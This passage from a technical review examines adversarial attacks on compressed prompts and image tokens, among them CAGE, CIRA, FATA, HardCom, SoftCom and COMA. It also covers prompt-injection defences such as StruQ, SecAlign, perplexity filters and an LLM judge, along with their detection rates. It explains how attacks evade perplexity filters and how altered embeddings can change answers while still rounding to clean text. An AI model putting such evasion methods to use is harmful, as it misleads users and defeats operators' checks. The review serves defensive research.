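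The low figure for earlier attacks makes compressed models look more robust than they are. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models under Visual Token Compression* (ICML 2026) explains why. An ordinary attack spreads its distortion over all the visual tokens, and the compressor then discards many of them, along with part of the distortion. The paper's attack, CAGE, concentrates the distortion on tokens that are likely to survive and raises distorted tokens in the compressor's ranking. It reduced the accuracy of compressed models more than the baseline attack did, and it does not require knowledge of which compressor a model uses or how many tokens the compressor keeps.

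CAGE is not designed to spare the uncompressed model, so its success may come from weaknesses the model already had. Li and colleagues designed their attack, CIRA (September 2026), to isolate the effect of compression. It uses gradients only from the vision encoder. One part of its objective reverses the importance ranking of the tokens, and the other keeps the content of the displaced tokens close to the original so that a model given all the tokens can still answer correctly.

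The experiments used LLaVA-1.5-7B on three sets of 1,000 questions, with four compressors that were each set to keep 192, 128, 64 and 32 tokens. A single altered image per question had to work in all sixteen settings.

| Attack | Success rate without compression | CSFR |
|---|---|---|
| VEAttack, an earlier attack on the encoder | 45.95% | 5.49% |
| CAGE | 50.20% | 5.92% |
| CAA | 3.32% | 3.24% |
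| CIRA | 6.92% | 20.35% |

CIRA's CSFR rose from 12.04% when the compressors kept 192 tokens to 28.78% when they kept 32. Li and colleagues also removed each part of the objective in turn, using one of the compressors, VisionZip. Removing the reversed ranking lowered the CSFR from 18.22% to 3.68%. Removing the protection for displaced tokens barely changed the CSFR but raised the success rate against the uncompressed model from 6.92% to 23.10%.

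In a further experiment, Li and colleagues tested the role of token selection directly. They took images that had caused compression-specific failures and, without changing the images, swapped 7.5% of the retained tokens for discarded ones. Random swaps restored the right answer in 17.4% of cases, while swaps guided by the correct answer restored it in 42.0%. Guided swaps could not serve as a defence because they require the answer in advance, but the result confirms that many of these failures depend on which tokens the compressor keeps.

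VEAttack and CAGE defeated the uncompressed model in about half of all cases, so an attacker who only wants wrong answers does not need compression. CIRA is harder to detect, because an operator who tests the model without compression and then deploys it with compression would miss most of the failures.

*Feature-Aware Token Attack for Compression-Triggered Stealthy Failures in Large Vision-Language Models* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, also September 2026) reports a similar result, but it shares five co-authors with the CIRA study, so it is not independent confirmation. Its attack, FATA, reduces the encoder's attention to the 64 most prominent tokens while preserving their content. FATA lowered average accuracy by only 3.5 points (from 93.2% to 89.7%) when the model kept all 576 tokens, but by 15.6 points when compression left 16.

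Yan and colleagues use a stricter denominator than the CSFR, counting only cases that the uncompressed model still gets right under attack. In the invented example, their rate would be 24/60, or 40%, instead of 30%. FATA scored 22.1% on this measure, CAA 15.7% and CAGE 43.1%. Out of 14,316 cases that the model answered correctly from clean, uncompressed images, CAGE caused an error before compression in 64.5%, and FATA in 5.3%. CAGE's high score therefore applies only to the minority of cases that the model still answered correctly under attack before compression.

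The reported figure for CAA varies greatly with the setup, from 47.61% in its own paper to 15.7% in the FATA study and 3.24% in the CIRA study. The three studies use different measures. Zhang and colleagues also fitted CAA to a known compressor, whereas Li and colleagues reused one image across all compressors. Accuracy under attack was sometimes higher with compression. In the FATA study, CAA cut accuracy on questions about text in images to 77.4% with all 576 tokens, but accuracy averaged 81.5% when the compressors kept only 192.

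### Whether compression brings wrong answers closer

In April 2026, Evans, Jandu and colleagues (2026), in *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction*, proposed a geometric explanation that does not depend on ranking tokens. They studied image classifiers and ordinary image compression such as JPEG. A classifier gives each class a score, and its margin on an image x is

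m(x) = f_y(x) − max_{k≠y} f_k(x)

The margin is the score of the correct class y minus the highest score of any other class, so it is positive when the answer is correct. Evans and colleagues argue that compression discards details that distinguish the classes, which shrinks the margin and lets a smaller perturbation change the answer. They took 100 correctly classified images and sampled many slightly altered versions of each. As JPEG compression became stronger, the classifier got fewer of these versions right and the average margin fell.

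They also state a bound on r, the distance within which no perturbation can change the answer:

r ≤ m(C(x)) / (L_f L_C)

C(x) is the compressed image, and L_C and L_f are the largest factors by which the compressor and the classifier can magnify a small change. The proof sketch supports the opposite inequality. If a perturbation of size d can change the margin by at most L_f L_C d, every perturbation smaller than m(C(x)) / (L_f L_C) is harmless, so r is at least that large. A smaller margin therefore weakens the guarantee, but it does not prove that a successful attack exists nearby.

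The experiments at equal perturbation sizes show only a small effect. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, a one-step attack at the smallest size tested left a standard classifier with 42.1% accuracy. The same attack on JPEG-compressed images left it with 38.2%. At the largest size, the figures were 4.5% and 3.8%. Ordinary compression loss could account for differences this small, because the comparison does not subtract it. On the larger ImageNet images, a stronger JPEG setting reduced accuracy from 67.28% to 54.67% without any attack.

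The order of the steps had a much larger effect. When Evans and colleagues attacked the original image and then compressed it, accuracy rose from 23.38% to 45.86%, because JPEG removed part of the perturbation.

For prompts, the amplifier argument applies most directly to an attacker who alters stored compressed vectors, since that attacker also acts after compression. SoftCom acts before compression, as did the attack that JPEG weakened. However, that attack did not account for JPEG, while SoftCom computes gradients through the compressor and can select changes that survive it. It is therefore unclear from the image results whether a soft compressor would amplify or weaken SoftCom's changes.

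Perturbation sizes are also harder to compare for prompts. A JPEG image has the same number of pixels as the original, so the size of a perturbation can be measured the same way before and after compression. ICAE's compressed vectors are fewer than the input embeddings and may have a different scale, so there is no obvious way to match perturbation sizes. The margin, however, has a counterpart in text, which is the log-probability of the right answer minus that of the most probable wrong one. It could be measured on the same questions with and without soft compression. No published study appears to have done this, so the amplifier argument remains a hypothesis for soft prompts.

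### Attacks on compressed text

HardCom, the other half of *CompressionAttack*, targets hard compressors, which delete words they score as predictable. It uses a separate language model to estimate how predictable each word is, then edits the text to change what the compressor keeps. It promotes a product by making its selling points less predictable, so that the compressor keeps them, or degrades it by making them more predictable, so that the compressor deletes them. The edits can be misspellings, extra spaces, synonyms, added punctuation, or changes to the adjectives and adverbs around a selling point. In one example, a few stray characters in a phone's description cause the compressor to drop the mentions of its titanium design and processor, and the backend model then prefers a rival phone.

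Liu and colleagues tested HardCom with two hard compressors, Selective Context and LLMLingua. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the backend model, HardCom's average success rate was 0.82 in product recommendation and 0.68 in question answering, compared with 0.22 and 0.15 without an attack. As with SoftCom, degradation was easier than promotion, with success rates of 0.92 to 0.98 versus 0.63 to 0.70.

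Liu and colleagues report no results for HardCom's edited texts without compression, and their experiment without an attack also used compression. This matters most for the adjective edits, since flattering words could sway a model that reads the full description. Changing adjectives gave a promotion rate of 0.69 with both compressors, only slightly above the 0.65 for misspellings and 0.63 for extra spaces. Misspelling a product's selling points should give a reader of the full text little reason to prefer it, so the compressor probably causes most of the effect. Running the edited texts without compression would show whether it does.

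The paper also compares SoftCom with JudgeDeceiver, an attack aimed at the backend model. JudgeDeceiver uses gradients through that model to write a text suffix that makes it select a chosen answer. With soft compression, JudgeDeceiver raised the question-answering error rate from 0.16 to 0.32 on ICAE and from 0.37 to 0.51 on AutoCompressors. SoftCom raised it much further. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to the compression stage, which JudgeDeceiver does not take into account. The CAGE paper gives the same explanation for images. Here too, a compressed system that withstands JudgeDeceiver may still fail against an attack built for its compressor.

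In their later work on COMA, Liu and colleagues give the damage a name, adversarial information loss. They define it as the extra distortion that an attacker causes beyond ordinary compression. *Fundamental Limits of Prompt Compression* (2024) provides a formal measure of distortion:

D = E[d(Y, φ(M, Q))]

Here M is the compressed prompt, Q the question, φ(M, Q) the model's output and Y the correct answer. The function d measures the error, and E takes the average over cases. If d is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, D is simply the error rate. Adversarial information loss then becomes

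D(attacked, compressed) − D(clean, compressed)

In the invented example, the difference is 60% − 20%, or 40 percentage points, which includes the 16 questions that also went wrong without compression. This difference separates the effect of the attack from ordinary compression loss, but it cannot separate a weakness of the compressor from one that the backend model already had.

COMA alters only the untrusted part of a prompt, such as a retrieved web page. The compressor processes this part together with trusted instructions under a shared length limit, so the alteration can make it discard evidence or safety rules elsewhere in the prompt, even if the altered words don't survive compression. COMA's average success rate was 0.71 over three tasks and six compressors, compared with 0.21 for the best competing method. It is unclear from the abstract whether any of the six are soft compressors.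 The mechanism could plausibly affect soft compressors such as ICAE, which also has a fixed number of slots for the whole text.

Wang's tests of CAPE, a system that uses the same effect to protect published text, include a control that the SoftCom experiments lack. Wang also inserted random invisible characters to check whether CAPE's choice of characters matters. When GPT-4.1 compressed long documents, the random characters produced an information loss of 1.4 on Wang's scale, compared with 41.8 for HardCom and 56.4 for CAPE. In a workflow built with the agent framework LangGraph, CAPE reduced accuracy on later tasks by 59.7%, while random characters reduced it by 2.1%. The choice of characters matters a great deal. But the compressors here are language models that write summaries, and the characters might impair their performance even without compression. Wang does not report how well the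 same models answer questions from the full protected text.

Compression can also remove an attack from text. *SecurityLingua* (2025) presents a hard compressor trained to defend against jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to bypass a model's safety training. Many jailbreaks surround a harmful request with distracting tokens. The compressor deletes these tokens and exposes the request. Like JPEG compression applied after an attack, this defence helps when it discards the perturbation.

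### Selecting tokens and blending them

Most of these image and text compressors rank tokens and drop those below a cut-off. If a compressor keeps 64 tokens and the 64th and 65th have almost equal scores, a tiny change to the input can swap them, and the language model loses one token entirely. ICAE and AutoCompressors have no such cut-off. They use attention to mix information from the whole text into every compressed vector, so a small change to the input alters the vectors continuously, though the change can still be steep.

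*Prompt Compression and Contrastive Conditioning for Controllability and Toxicity Reduction* (Wingate et al., 2022) found that soft compression tends to lose specifics before general content. An attack on a soft compressor might therefore blur or replace a fact that an attack on a hard compressor would delete.

Blending does not necessarily make a compressor safer. PruMerge, which selects some image tokens and merges others into them, had the highest CSFR of the four compressors in the CIRA study, at 31.96%, while the other three averaged between about 15% and 18%. But PruMerge selects tokens first, so CIRA's reversed ranking can affect it in a way that has no exact equivalent in ICAE.

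The closest equivalent of a ranking in a soft compressor is the set of attention weights, which determine how much each input token contributes to each compressed vector. Researchers could therefore adapt Zhang and colleagues' experiment to soft prompts by feeding the attacked embeddings into ICAE while fixing the memory tokens' attention weights at their values for the clean text. If the model then answered correctly again, the attack would work mainly by diverting attention from the relevant words; otherwise, it would work mainly by corrupting the information those words carry.

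### The control SoftCom would need

Liu and colleagues ran SoftCom without an uncompressed control. In their "no attack" condition, clean text still passes through the compressor. They also report no results for the backend model reading SoftCom's altered embeddings directly. The success rates therefore cannot show how much of the weakness comes from compression.

The missing experiment would be easy to run because, in both systems, the compressor and the backend model use the same embeddings for text, so the backend model can take the altered embeddings directly as input. An experimenter would ask each question four times, using the clean and the attacked passage, each with and without compression, and then calculate the CSFR.

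Product recommendation has no correct answer, so compression-specific failure would need a different definition. The experiment would keep only cases where the model recommends the same product from the clean descriptions with and without compression. A degradation attack would cause a compression-specific failure if the model still recommended that product from the full attacked input but not from the compressed version. A promotion attack would cause one if the model recommended the attacker's product only after compression.

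It is hard to predict whether inputs attacked by SoftCom would also fail without compression. SoftCom targets the compressed vectors rather than the final answer, so the uncompressed model might be less affected. But ICAE's compressor and backend model are almost identical, so embeddings that disrupt one may well disrupt the other. If most attacked inputs also failed without compression, SoftCom would be an ordinary embedding attack rather than one that exploits a weakness specific to compression.

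A low CSFR for the current version of SoftCom would not rule out compression-specific weaknesses. CAGE's CSFR was only 5.92% because it also spoiled so many answers without compression, while CIRA found far more compression-specific failures in the same compressors. A fair search for these failures in soft prompts would need an attack designed, like CIRA, to preserve the uncompressed model's answer.

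## What a check of the text can detect

Few operators will run every prompt both with and without compression to compare the answers. A text check takes less compute because it only inspects the prompt's words before compression. An attack can escape this check in three ways: the altered vectors never came from text, they round back to the original text, or the attacker edits the text and the result looks ordinary. Liu and colleagues tested five defences against SoftCom, and none detected more than 17% of the attacked inputs. They did not report how often the same defences flag clean text, so the low detection rates are weak evidence that SoftCom is hard to detect.

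### Vectors that never had a text

A text check cannot detect an attack in which someone sends vectors straight to a model or overwrites compressed vectors in storage, because the attacker supplies no text. An operator could round the vectors to their nearest tokens and check the resulting words, but those words may have little to do with the vectors' effect. In an extreme case, Khashabi and colleagues trained soft prompts to round to unrelated texts. Bailey, Ahdritz and colleagues (2023) found in *Soft Prompting Might Be a Bug, Not a Feature* that soft prompts occupy different regions of the embedding space from natural language, and they warn that comparing the two directly may be misleading.

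Rounding is even less useful for compressed vectors, because clean ones don't have to correspond to words either. ICAE's training does not require its memory slots to lie close to token embeddings, so a slot that rounds to nonsense isn't evidence of tampering.

### Vectors that round back to the original text

An attack can change a soft prompt's vectors without changing the text produced by rounding each vector to its nearest token. Suppose a vocabulary has two tokens, with embeddings at (1, 0) and (0, 1), and an attacker moves a prompt vector from (1, 0) to (0.9, 0.3). The altered vector is about 0.32 from the first token and 1.14 from the second, so it still rounds to the first token.

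Suppose also that the model computes a readout, a weighted sum of the two numbers, and answers "yes" if it is positive and "no" if it is negative. With weights of (1, −4), the readout changes as follows:

original: 1 × 1 − 4 × 0 = 1

altered: 1 × 0.9 − 4 × 0.3 = −0.3

The answer flips from "yes" to "no", although the text is the same. This is possible because rounding and the readout have different boundaries. Rounding returns the first token as long as the first number is larger than the second, and the nearest point where the two are equal is 0.71 away from (1, 0). The nearest point where the readout is zero is only 0.24 away, so an attacker can change the answer with a perturbation much too small to change the token.

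Real embeddings have thousands of numbers, and many tiny shifts can add up to a large effect. Suppose the weights have an average size of 1, and each of 4,096 numbers moves by 0.01 in whichever direction lowers the readout. The vector moves only 0.01 × √4096 = 0.64, but the readout falls by 0.01 × 4096 ≈ 41. Language models are far more complicated than a weighted sum, but an attacker can still use gradients to find which way to shift each number.

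*Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) found that altered embeddings can change a real model's behaviour and still round back to exactly the original prompt.

*An Embedding-Space Adversarial Attack against the Qwen Large Language Model* (Miljković, Gnjatović and colleagues, 2026) gives a harmless example from an uncompressed model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The prompt listed three scores from a maths test, 91 for Marko, 88 for Milan and 62 for Dusan, and asked who had the best result. The model correctly named Marko, but it named Milan after the researchers shifted the prompt's embeddings. They selected this one example to show that the attack is possible, so it does not provide a success rate. They did not change the prompt's text or convert the altered vectors back into words. A filter that read the stored prompt would therefore have found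 nothing wrong, whichever words the vectors were closest to.

These attacks require someone who can supply embeddings to the model. Miljković and colleagues suggest that an attacker might do so through a programming interface, software between the user and the model, or a compromised component. If perturbed vectors round back to the original text, an attacker who converted them to text for a web page would publish the original, and the compressor would compute its usual embeddings from it.

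### Edited text that looks ordinary

An attacker who can only publish text has to change the words and hope that the new ones look normal. How hard this is depends on what the check measures. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* illustrates the problem with perplexity. That 2024 paper gives GPT-2's perplexity for three short sentences:

| Sentence | Perplexity |
|---|---|
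| This film is good | 137 |
| This film is bad | 237 |
| This film is goodd | 1,045 |

The misspelling multiplies the perplexity by more than seven without changing the meaning, while changing "good" to "bad" reverses the meaning but less than doubles the perplexity. A perplexity filter is therefore better at detecting clumsy edits than harmful ones. If an attacker can distort the compressed vectors by swapping one common word for another, the swap may change the perplexity too little for the filter to detect.

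### Detection rates for SoftCom

Liu and colleagues tested two perplexity filters, two language models trained to resist hidden instructions, and GPT-5 as a judge of the text. They ran the tests with LLMLingua and ICAE, so the SoftCom results apparently concern ICAE alone. The table gives the reported detection rates for SoftCom's suffix variant and for "edit", the paper's label for changes to the document's own tokens.

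| Defence | Promotion, suffix | Promotion, edit | Degradation, suffix | Degradation, edit | Questions, suffix | Questions, edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 7.5% | 13.0% | 3.5% | 9.0% | 1.77% | 2.46% |
| Windowed perplexity | 6.0% | 17.0% | 3.5% | 9.0% | 3.60% | 3.60% |
| StruQ | 9.0% | 2.0% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 7.31% | 5.18% |
| SecAlign | 10.0% | 9.0% | 2.0% | 1.5% | 7.31% | 8.96% |
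| GPT-5 | 10.0% | 5.0% | 9.0% | 5.0% | 4.96% | 3.60% |

The paper's introduction puts the detection rates below 10%, but the perplexity filters reached 13% and 17% on edited promotion texts.

Every rate for product recommendation is a multiple of 0.5%, which suggests that the researchers ran the defences on all 200 attacked inputs. Promotion succeeded against ICAE in only 35% to 46% of cases, so most of the promotion texts in these trials probably came from failed attacks. The rates therefore do not measure how often a defence would catch a successful attack.

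### Perplexity filters

A perplexity filter flags any text whose perplexity exceeds a fixed threshold. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) tested such filters on GCG, an attack that uses gradients to find a string of tokens, usually gibberish, to append to a prompt. With the threshold set at the highest perplexity of any prompt in a reference set, the filter caught at least 99% of the attacked prompts on each of five models.

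A filter that measures perplexity over a whole text can miss a short burst of gibberish. In a 200-token passage with a perplexity of 20, replacing ten neighbouring tokens with ones that each have a probability of 1 in 8,000 raises the overall perplexity only to about 27. A windowed filter divides the text into short pieces and flags it if any piece exceeds the threshold. A ten-token window over the replaced tokens would have a perplexity of 8,000.

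An attacker who knows about the filter can include perplexity in the search. Jain and colleagues tried this by minimising

L = (1 − α) L_target + α L_ppl

where L_target measures how far the model is from the output the attacker wants, L_ppl measures the perplexity of the text, and α sets the balance between them. With α at 0.1, the attacks almost always passed the ordinary filter. The windowed filter was harder to evade, and attacks with a 20-token string passed it in only 17% of cases. Shortening the string to ten tokens raised this to 32%, and the attack's own success rate rose from 32% to 52%. At higher values of α the attack stopped working. Real text offers fewer ways to satisfy both goals than freely adjustable vectors do, so a windowed filter may still hinder attackers who have to publish words, at least with the search methods of 2023.

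The windowed filter flagged no more than 6% of the suffixes from SoftCom's suffix variant, which is lower than expected. SoftCom has no term for the perplexity of the input text, and the suffix variant has no penalty for odd wording at all, so its suffixes should look like GCG's strings once converted to words. The threshold may have been too high, or the filter may not have checked the suffix.

The choice of scoring model may also have lowered the rates. Liu and colleagues used GPT-2, a model from 2019. *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026), a study of recognising machine-written text, compared GPT-2 with the larger GPT-Neo as scoring models. GPT-2 tended to do worse on texts altered to evade detection, and it raised the false-alarm rate by about six percentage points.

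Liu and colleagues' description of the calculation is also puzzling because they combined GPT-2 with cl100k_base, a tokenizer made for later OpenAI models. GPT-2 has its own vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and the same token number stands for different text in the two vocabularies. The researchers may have used the newer tokenizer only to count tokens or divide the text into windows. If they fed its token numbers directly into GPT-2, the perplexities would be meaningless.

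### StruQ and SecAlign

StruQ and SecAlign protect language models from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in a document and the model obeys it. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) separates the developer's instruction from the data with reserved tokens and filters any imitation of these tokens out of the data. It then fine-tunes the model on a mix of clean examples and examples with an extra instruction in the data. The correct response always answers the developer's instruction, so the model learns to ignore the extra one. On a Llama model, StruQ reduced the success rate of all hand-written attacks to below 2% and that of GCG from 97% to 58%.

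Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, also train the model away from the wrong response. Each training example contains an input x with a hidden instruction, a good response y_w to the real instruction and a bad response y_l to the hidden one. The loss is

L = −log σ(β log [π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)])

Here π is the model being trained, π_ref is a copy from before this training, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a fixed weight. The loss falls as the model's preference for the good response grows relative to the earlier copy's. SecAlign reduced the success rate of the strongest attack tested from 89% to 1% on Mistral-7B-Instruct and from 97% to 8% on Llama3-8B-Instruct.

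The StruQ and SecAlign studies counted an attack as successful if the model obeyed a hidden command, such as one to print the word "Hacked". SoftCom's altered passages need not contain any command. The model follows the user's genuine instruction to answer a question, but its answer is wrong because the compressed passage has changed. Neither defence trains a model to distrust facts in the data, and a question-answering system could not work with a model that did. The StruQ paper also distinguishes prompt injection from adversarial examples, which lower a model's performance. Low rates against SoftCom are therefore weak evidence of how well either defence works against prompt injection.

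The meaning of "detection rate" is also unclear, since neither defence flags attacks. The SecAlign paper excludes methods that detect an attack and refuse to respond, and it requires the model to answer the real instruction even under attack. Liu and colleagues used the StruQ and SecAlign models as backend models, but they do not define detection. The rate is unlikely to be the share of attacks that failed, because promotion with a suffix failed in 65% of cases on ICAE without any defence, far above the detection rates of 9% and 10% reported with StruQ and SecAlign. It could be the share of successful attacks that the defended model reversed.

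StruQ and SecAlign are also hard to test with soft compression, because ICAE's slots are made for one model and these defences change the model's weights. Both defences train the model to ignore instructions in data that arrives as text, whereas ICAE delivers the data as vectors. A fair test would require retraining the compressor for the defended model and checking, before any attack, that the model still answers clean questions correctly.

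### GPT-5 as a judge

The judge is GPT-5 in the last version of the paper and GPT-4o-mini in an earlier one. It assesses whether the text is natural, coherent and consistent in its intent, without a clean copy for comparison. This check suits SoftCom better than a search for hidden commands, because a language model can notice a strange phrase without knowing its purpose. GPT-5 flagged 9% to 10% of the suffix attacks in product recommendation and 5% of the edits.

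Such rates can depend heavily on the question put to the judge. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) tested a model's ability to detect injections in prompts, using three different descriptions of what an injection is. The detection rate ranged from 22.8% to 81.6%. The same paper tested ShieldGemma, a content moderation model, as a classifier. It detected between 47% and 98% of attacks, depending on the attack and the target model, but also flagged many harmless emails. Liu and colleagues' results with a single judge cover only one set-up, and the judge might have caught many more attacks with a differently worded question.

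### Which text the detectors read

Liu and colleagues assume the defender sees only "the final input text fed into the compression module". They describe no step that turns SoftCom's vectors into words, so readers have to infer the detectors' input separately for each variant.

For the suffix variant, the detectors could have received the original passage followed by the most heavily weighted token at each new position. If the suffix existed only as vectors, they could have received the passage alone. That text would be clean, so the reported rates would be false-alarm rates.

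For token mixtures and noise, conversion to text can restore the original words, so a detector has nothing to find. The "edit" columns do not specify whether the texts came from token mixtures, noise or both.

At least some noise attacks seem to have produced visible changes. Liu and colleagues write that changes in the embedding space introduce incoherent wording that is "easily detected by both humans and automated detectors". This is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that existing defences fail, unless the trials mostly used token mixtures or the detectors were poorly calibrated.

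A low detection rate can mean that the attack was subtle, that conversion erased it, or that the detector never received the altered part. An experimenter could distinguish these cases by saving the exact string given to each detector and counting only the attacks that still succeed with that string.

### Why a detection rate needs a false-alarm rate

A detector's usefulness depends on how often it flags clean texts as well as how often it catches attacks. A program that flagged one text in twenty at random would detect 5% of attacks, but it would also flag 5% of clean texts, so an alarm would be no evidence of an attack. If a detector catches 5% of attacks and flags only 0.1% of clean texts, an attacked text is 50 times as likely as a clean one to raise an alarm.

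The detection rate also depends on the filter's threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but flags more clean text, and at zero the filter would flag everything. Liu and colleagues don't report their thresholds or how often their filters flagged clean text. The windowed filter caught fewer suffix attacks in promotion than the ordinary one (6.0% against 7.5%), which is possible only if the two used different thresholds. The most surprising window in a text is normally at least as surprising as the average, so at the same threshold the windowed filter should catch at least as many attacks.

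False alarms in earlier work were about as common as detections in the SoftCom trials. When Jain and colleagues ran their filters on ordinary instructions, the basic filter flagged 6.3% on average and the windowed one 8.9%. The highest rate was 16.2%, for the windowed filter with the model Guanaco. They considered it untenable to reject about one harmless prompt in ten. These figures come from other texts, models and thresholds, so one cannot subtract them from SoftCom's detection rates.

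Some kinds of text are especially likely to cause false alarms. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* mentions code, web addresses and mathematics, which naturally have high perplexity. Product descriptions full of model numbers and technical specifications might also cause false alarms. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), perplexity varied so much between inputs that any threshold would have caused many false alarms or missed many attacks. The attack raised the average perplexity of only 9 of the 21 inputs.

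Plotting the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold shows a detector's performance more clearly. *PoisonedRAG* (2024), a study of malicious texts planted in a searchable document collection, does this for perplexity. Thresholds that caught most of the malicious texts also flagged a large share of the clean ones, so perplexity could not separate the two. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* instead sets the threshold to give an acceptable false-alarm rate on clean text, then measures detection.

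In the SoftCom trials, both perplexity filters flagged 0% of the descriptions that HardCom had edited for degradation. If clean descriptions often exceeded the thresholds, some of these lightly edited ones should have too. The false-alarm rate on such descriptions may therefore have been low, and SoftCom's flag rates of 3.5% to 9% in degradation may reflect real traces of the attack. This evidence is imperfect because HardCom's degradation attack is designed to make important words more predictable, which can lower perplexity.

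With only 200 inputs, a measured rate of 5% is compatible with a true rate of roughly 3% to 9%, so many of the differences in the table could be due to chance. The researchers also do not report how well the detectors performed on an attack that the detectors should catch, such as the plain commands they compared with SoftCom. High detection rates on those commands would have shown that the detectors worked in this set-up.

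### Stealth scores

Liu and colleagues also report a stealth score for SoftCom, the cosine similarity between the original input and the altered one. They calculated it only for attacks that succeeded.

| Variant | Product recommendation | Question answering | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix | 0.887 | 0.983 | 0.935 |
| Token mixtures | 0.932 | 0.978 | 0.955 |
| Noise | 0.845 | 0.979 | 0.912 |

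The paper does not specify which vectors represent the two inputs. A suffix makes the input longer, so the embeddings cannot be compared directly. They must first be averaged, or a separate model must turn each text into one vector. Either method dilutes local changes. In a long passage, a few absurd words like "Errorf Mars" might barely lower the similarity score, although a reader would notice them at once.

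A change with a high score can still have a large effect on the model. In the toy case, the cosine between (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.3) is 0.95, as high as the average for token mixtures, but the readout changes sign. The score also compares only the compressor's inputs, so it does not measure changes in the compressed vectors. In question answering, the noise variant scored 0.979 for stealth, but in SoftCom's ablation on the same task, the compressed vectors apparently had a cosine of −0.50 with the originals.

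## Checks on the vectors and training against altered embeddings

Someone who runs a soft compressor can inspect the prompt's text, the compressed vectors, the backend model's activations (the numbers its layers compute while producing an answer) and the answers. Liu and colleagues assumed a defender who has only the text, so they tried no checks on the other three for SoftCom. The relevant measurements come from clean soft prompts, attacked images and attacks on uncompressed models, so any conclusion about attacked soft prompts is an inference.

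### Lost information in xRAG vectors

*Detecting Overflow in Compressed Token Representations for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Belikova, Rozhevskii and colleagues, 2026) looks for signs of overflow, where a compressed vector no longer holds the information needed to answer a question. A case counts as overflow when the model answers correctly from the full text but wrongly from the xRAG vector. All the documents were clean, so the study covers ordinary compression loss, not attacks.

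They judged their detectors by AUC, the area under the curve that plots detection rate against false-alarm rate as the threshold on the detector's score varies. AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

One group of detectors used saturation statistics, which describe the shape of a vector without reference to any question. Hoyer's index, for example, measures how far a few large numbers dominate the vector:

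H(v) = (√d − ‖v‖₁/‖v‖₂) / (√d − 1)

Here d is the number of entries in the vector, ‖v‖₁ is the sum of their absolute values and ‖v‖₂ is the vector's Euclidean length. The index is 0 if all entries have the same absolute value and 1 if only one is nonzero. Belikova and colleagues expected overflowed vectors to look flat and noisy, and informative ones to have a few strong peaks.

The statistics separated xRAG vectors from ordinary tokens with an AUC above 0.95, but they barely predicted overflow. An operator already knows which vectors came from the compressor, so the separation is useful mainly if someone has replaced them with ordinary token embeddings. SoftCom's altered vectors come from the real compressor and may well have normal statistics. The difference in spectral entropy, one of the statistics, also depended on which tokens the xRAG vectors were compared with. It was 87% for tokens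 from uncompressed prompts but only 0.1% for the other tokens in the same compressed prompt.

Probes, small classifiers that take the vectors themselves as input, gave better results. The table shows the average AUC for predicting overflow on three sets of questions.

| Information used by the detector | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Saturation statistics | 0.54 |
| Length, perplexity and redundancy of the text | 0.58 |
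| The model's attention to the xRAG vector | 0.62 |
| The document's vectors | 0.67 |
| The document's and the question's vectors | 0.72 |

The question being asked matters because the same vector may hold enough information to answer one question but not another. The best probe runs before the backend model reads anything, and using the model's internal layers instead gave nearly the same AUC. The check therefore takes little compute, but it requires access to the retrieval model's vectors and the projector's output.

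An AUC of 0.72 is modest for a filter. If the scores of both groups followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold with 5% false alarms would detect only about 21% of overflow cases. Belikova and colleagues also describe the accuracy as relatively low. They propose using the probe to screen out poor compressions before the model answers. A false alarm would then only require some extra computing, because the model could read the full text instead.

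If an attack erases the fact a question asks about, the probe might classify the resulting vector as overflow. It might miss a targeted attack, because a vector that carries a false but relevant answer could still match the question well. Running the probe on vectors from an attacked xRAG system would test both guesses.

### Monitoring activations at several stages

Yan and colleagues tested detectors on attacked images, including those from their own attack, FATA. Their detector, ML-ATD, needs access to the activations of the vision encoder, the language model and the projector between them. At each of ten points, it averages the activations over the image and scales the result to length 1. It then measures how far this vector lies along a fixed direction from the average for harmless images to the average for attacked ones. The harmless examples included images with random noise, so that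 noise alone would not trigger the detector. The attacked examples came from a simpler version of FATA that only suppresses attention.

The table compares the detection rates of ML-ATD and two older detectors at a false-alarm rate of 5%. Feature squeezing checks whether simple transformations of the image change the model's answer, and the Mahalanobis detector measures how far the encoder's features lie from those of clean images.

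| Attack | Feature squeezing | Mahalanobis | ML-ATD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention-only version of FATA | 6.4% | 27.8% | 80.1% |
| CAGE | 14.7% | 64.7% | 69.4% |
| CAA | 2.7% | 46.8% | 53.3% |
| FATA | 2.4% | 13.4% | 49.7% |

ML-ATD did best on the attack that supplied its examples, and it missed half of the FATA images. Each of its figures is an average over three separate detectors, one per stage, with thresholds set on the test data, so no single working detector had these exact rates. The attacks were also not designed to avoid detection, but an attacker who knew the direction could add a penalty for moving along it.

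FATA had a higher AUC than CAA under ML-ATD (0.828 against 0.802) but a lower detection rate. AUC covers every threshold, including those that raise too many false alarms for practical use, so an operator should compare detection rates at a tolerable false alarm rate. Even a 5% false alarm rate may be too high. If one input in 1,000 carries an attack, a detector with FATA's figures would catch about five of the ten attacks in 10,000 inputs and raise about 500 false alarms.

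The method could be adapted to ICAE by monitoring the compressor's layers, the memory slots and the backend model, using SoftCom's outputs as the attacked examples. Yan and colleagues worked only with image tokens, so its detection rate on soft prompts is unknown.

### Decoding the vectors back into text

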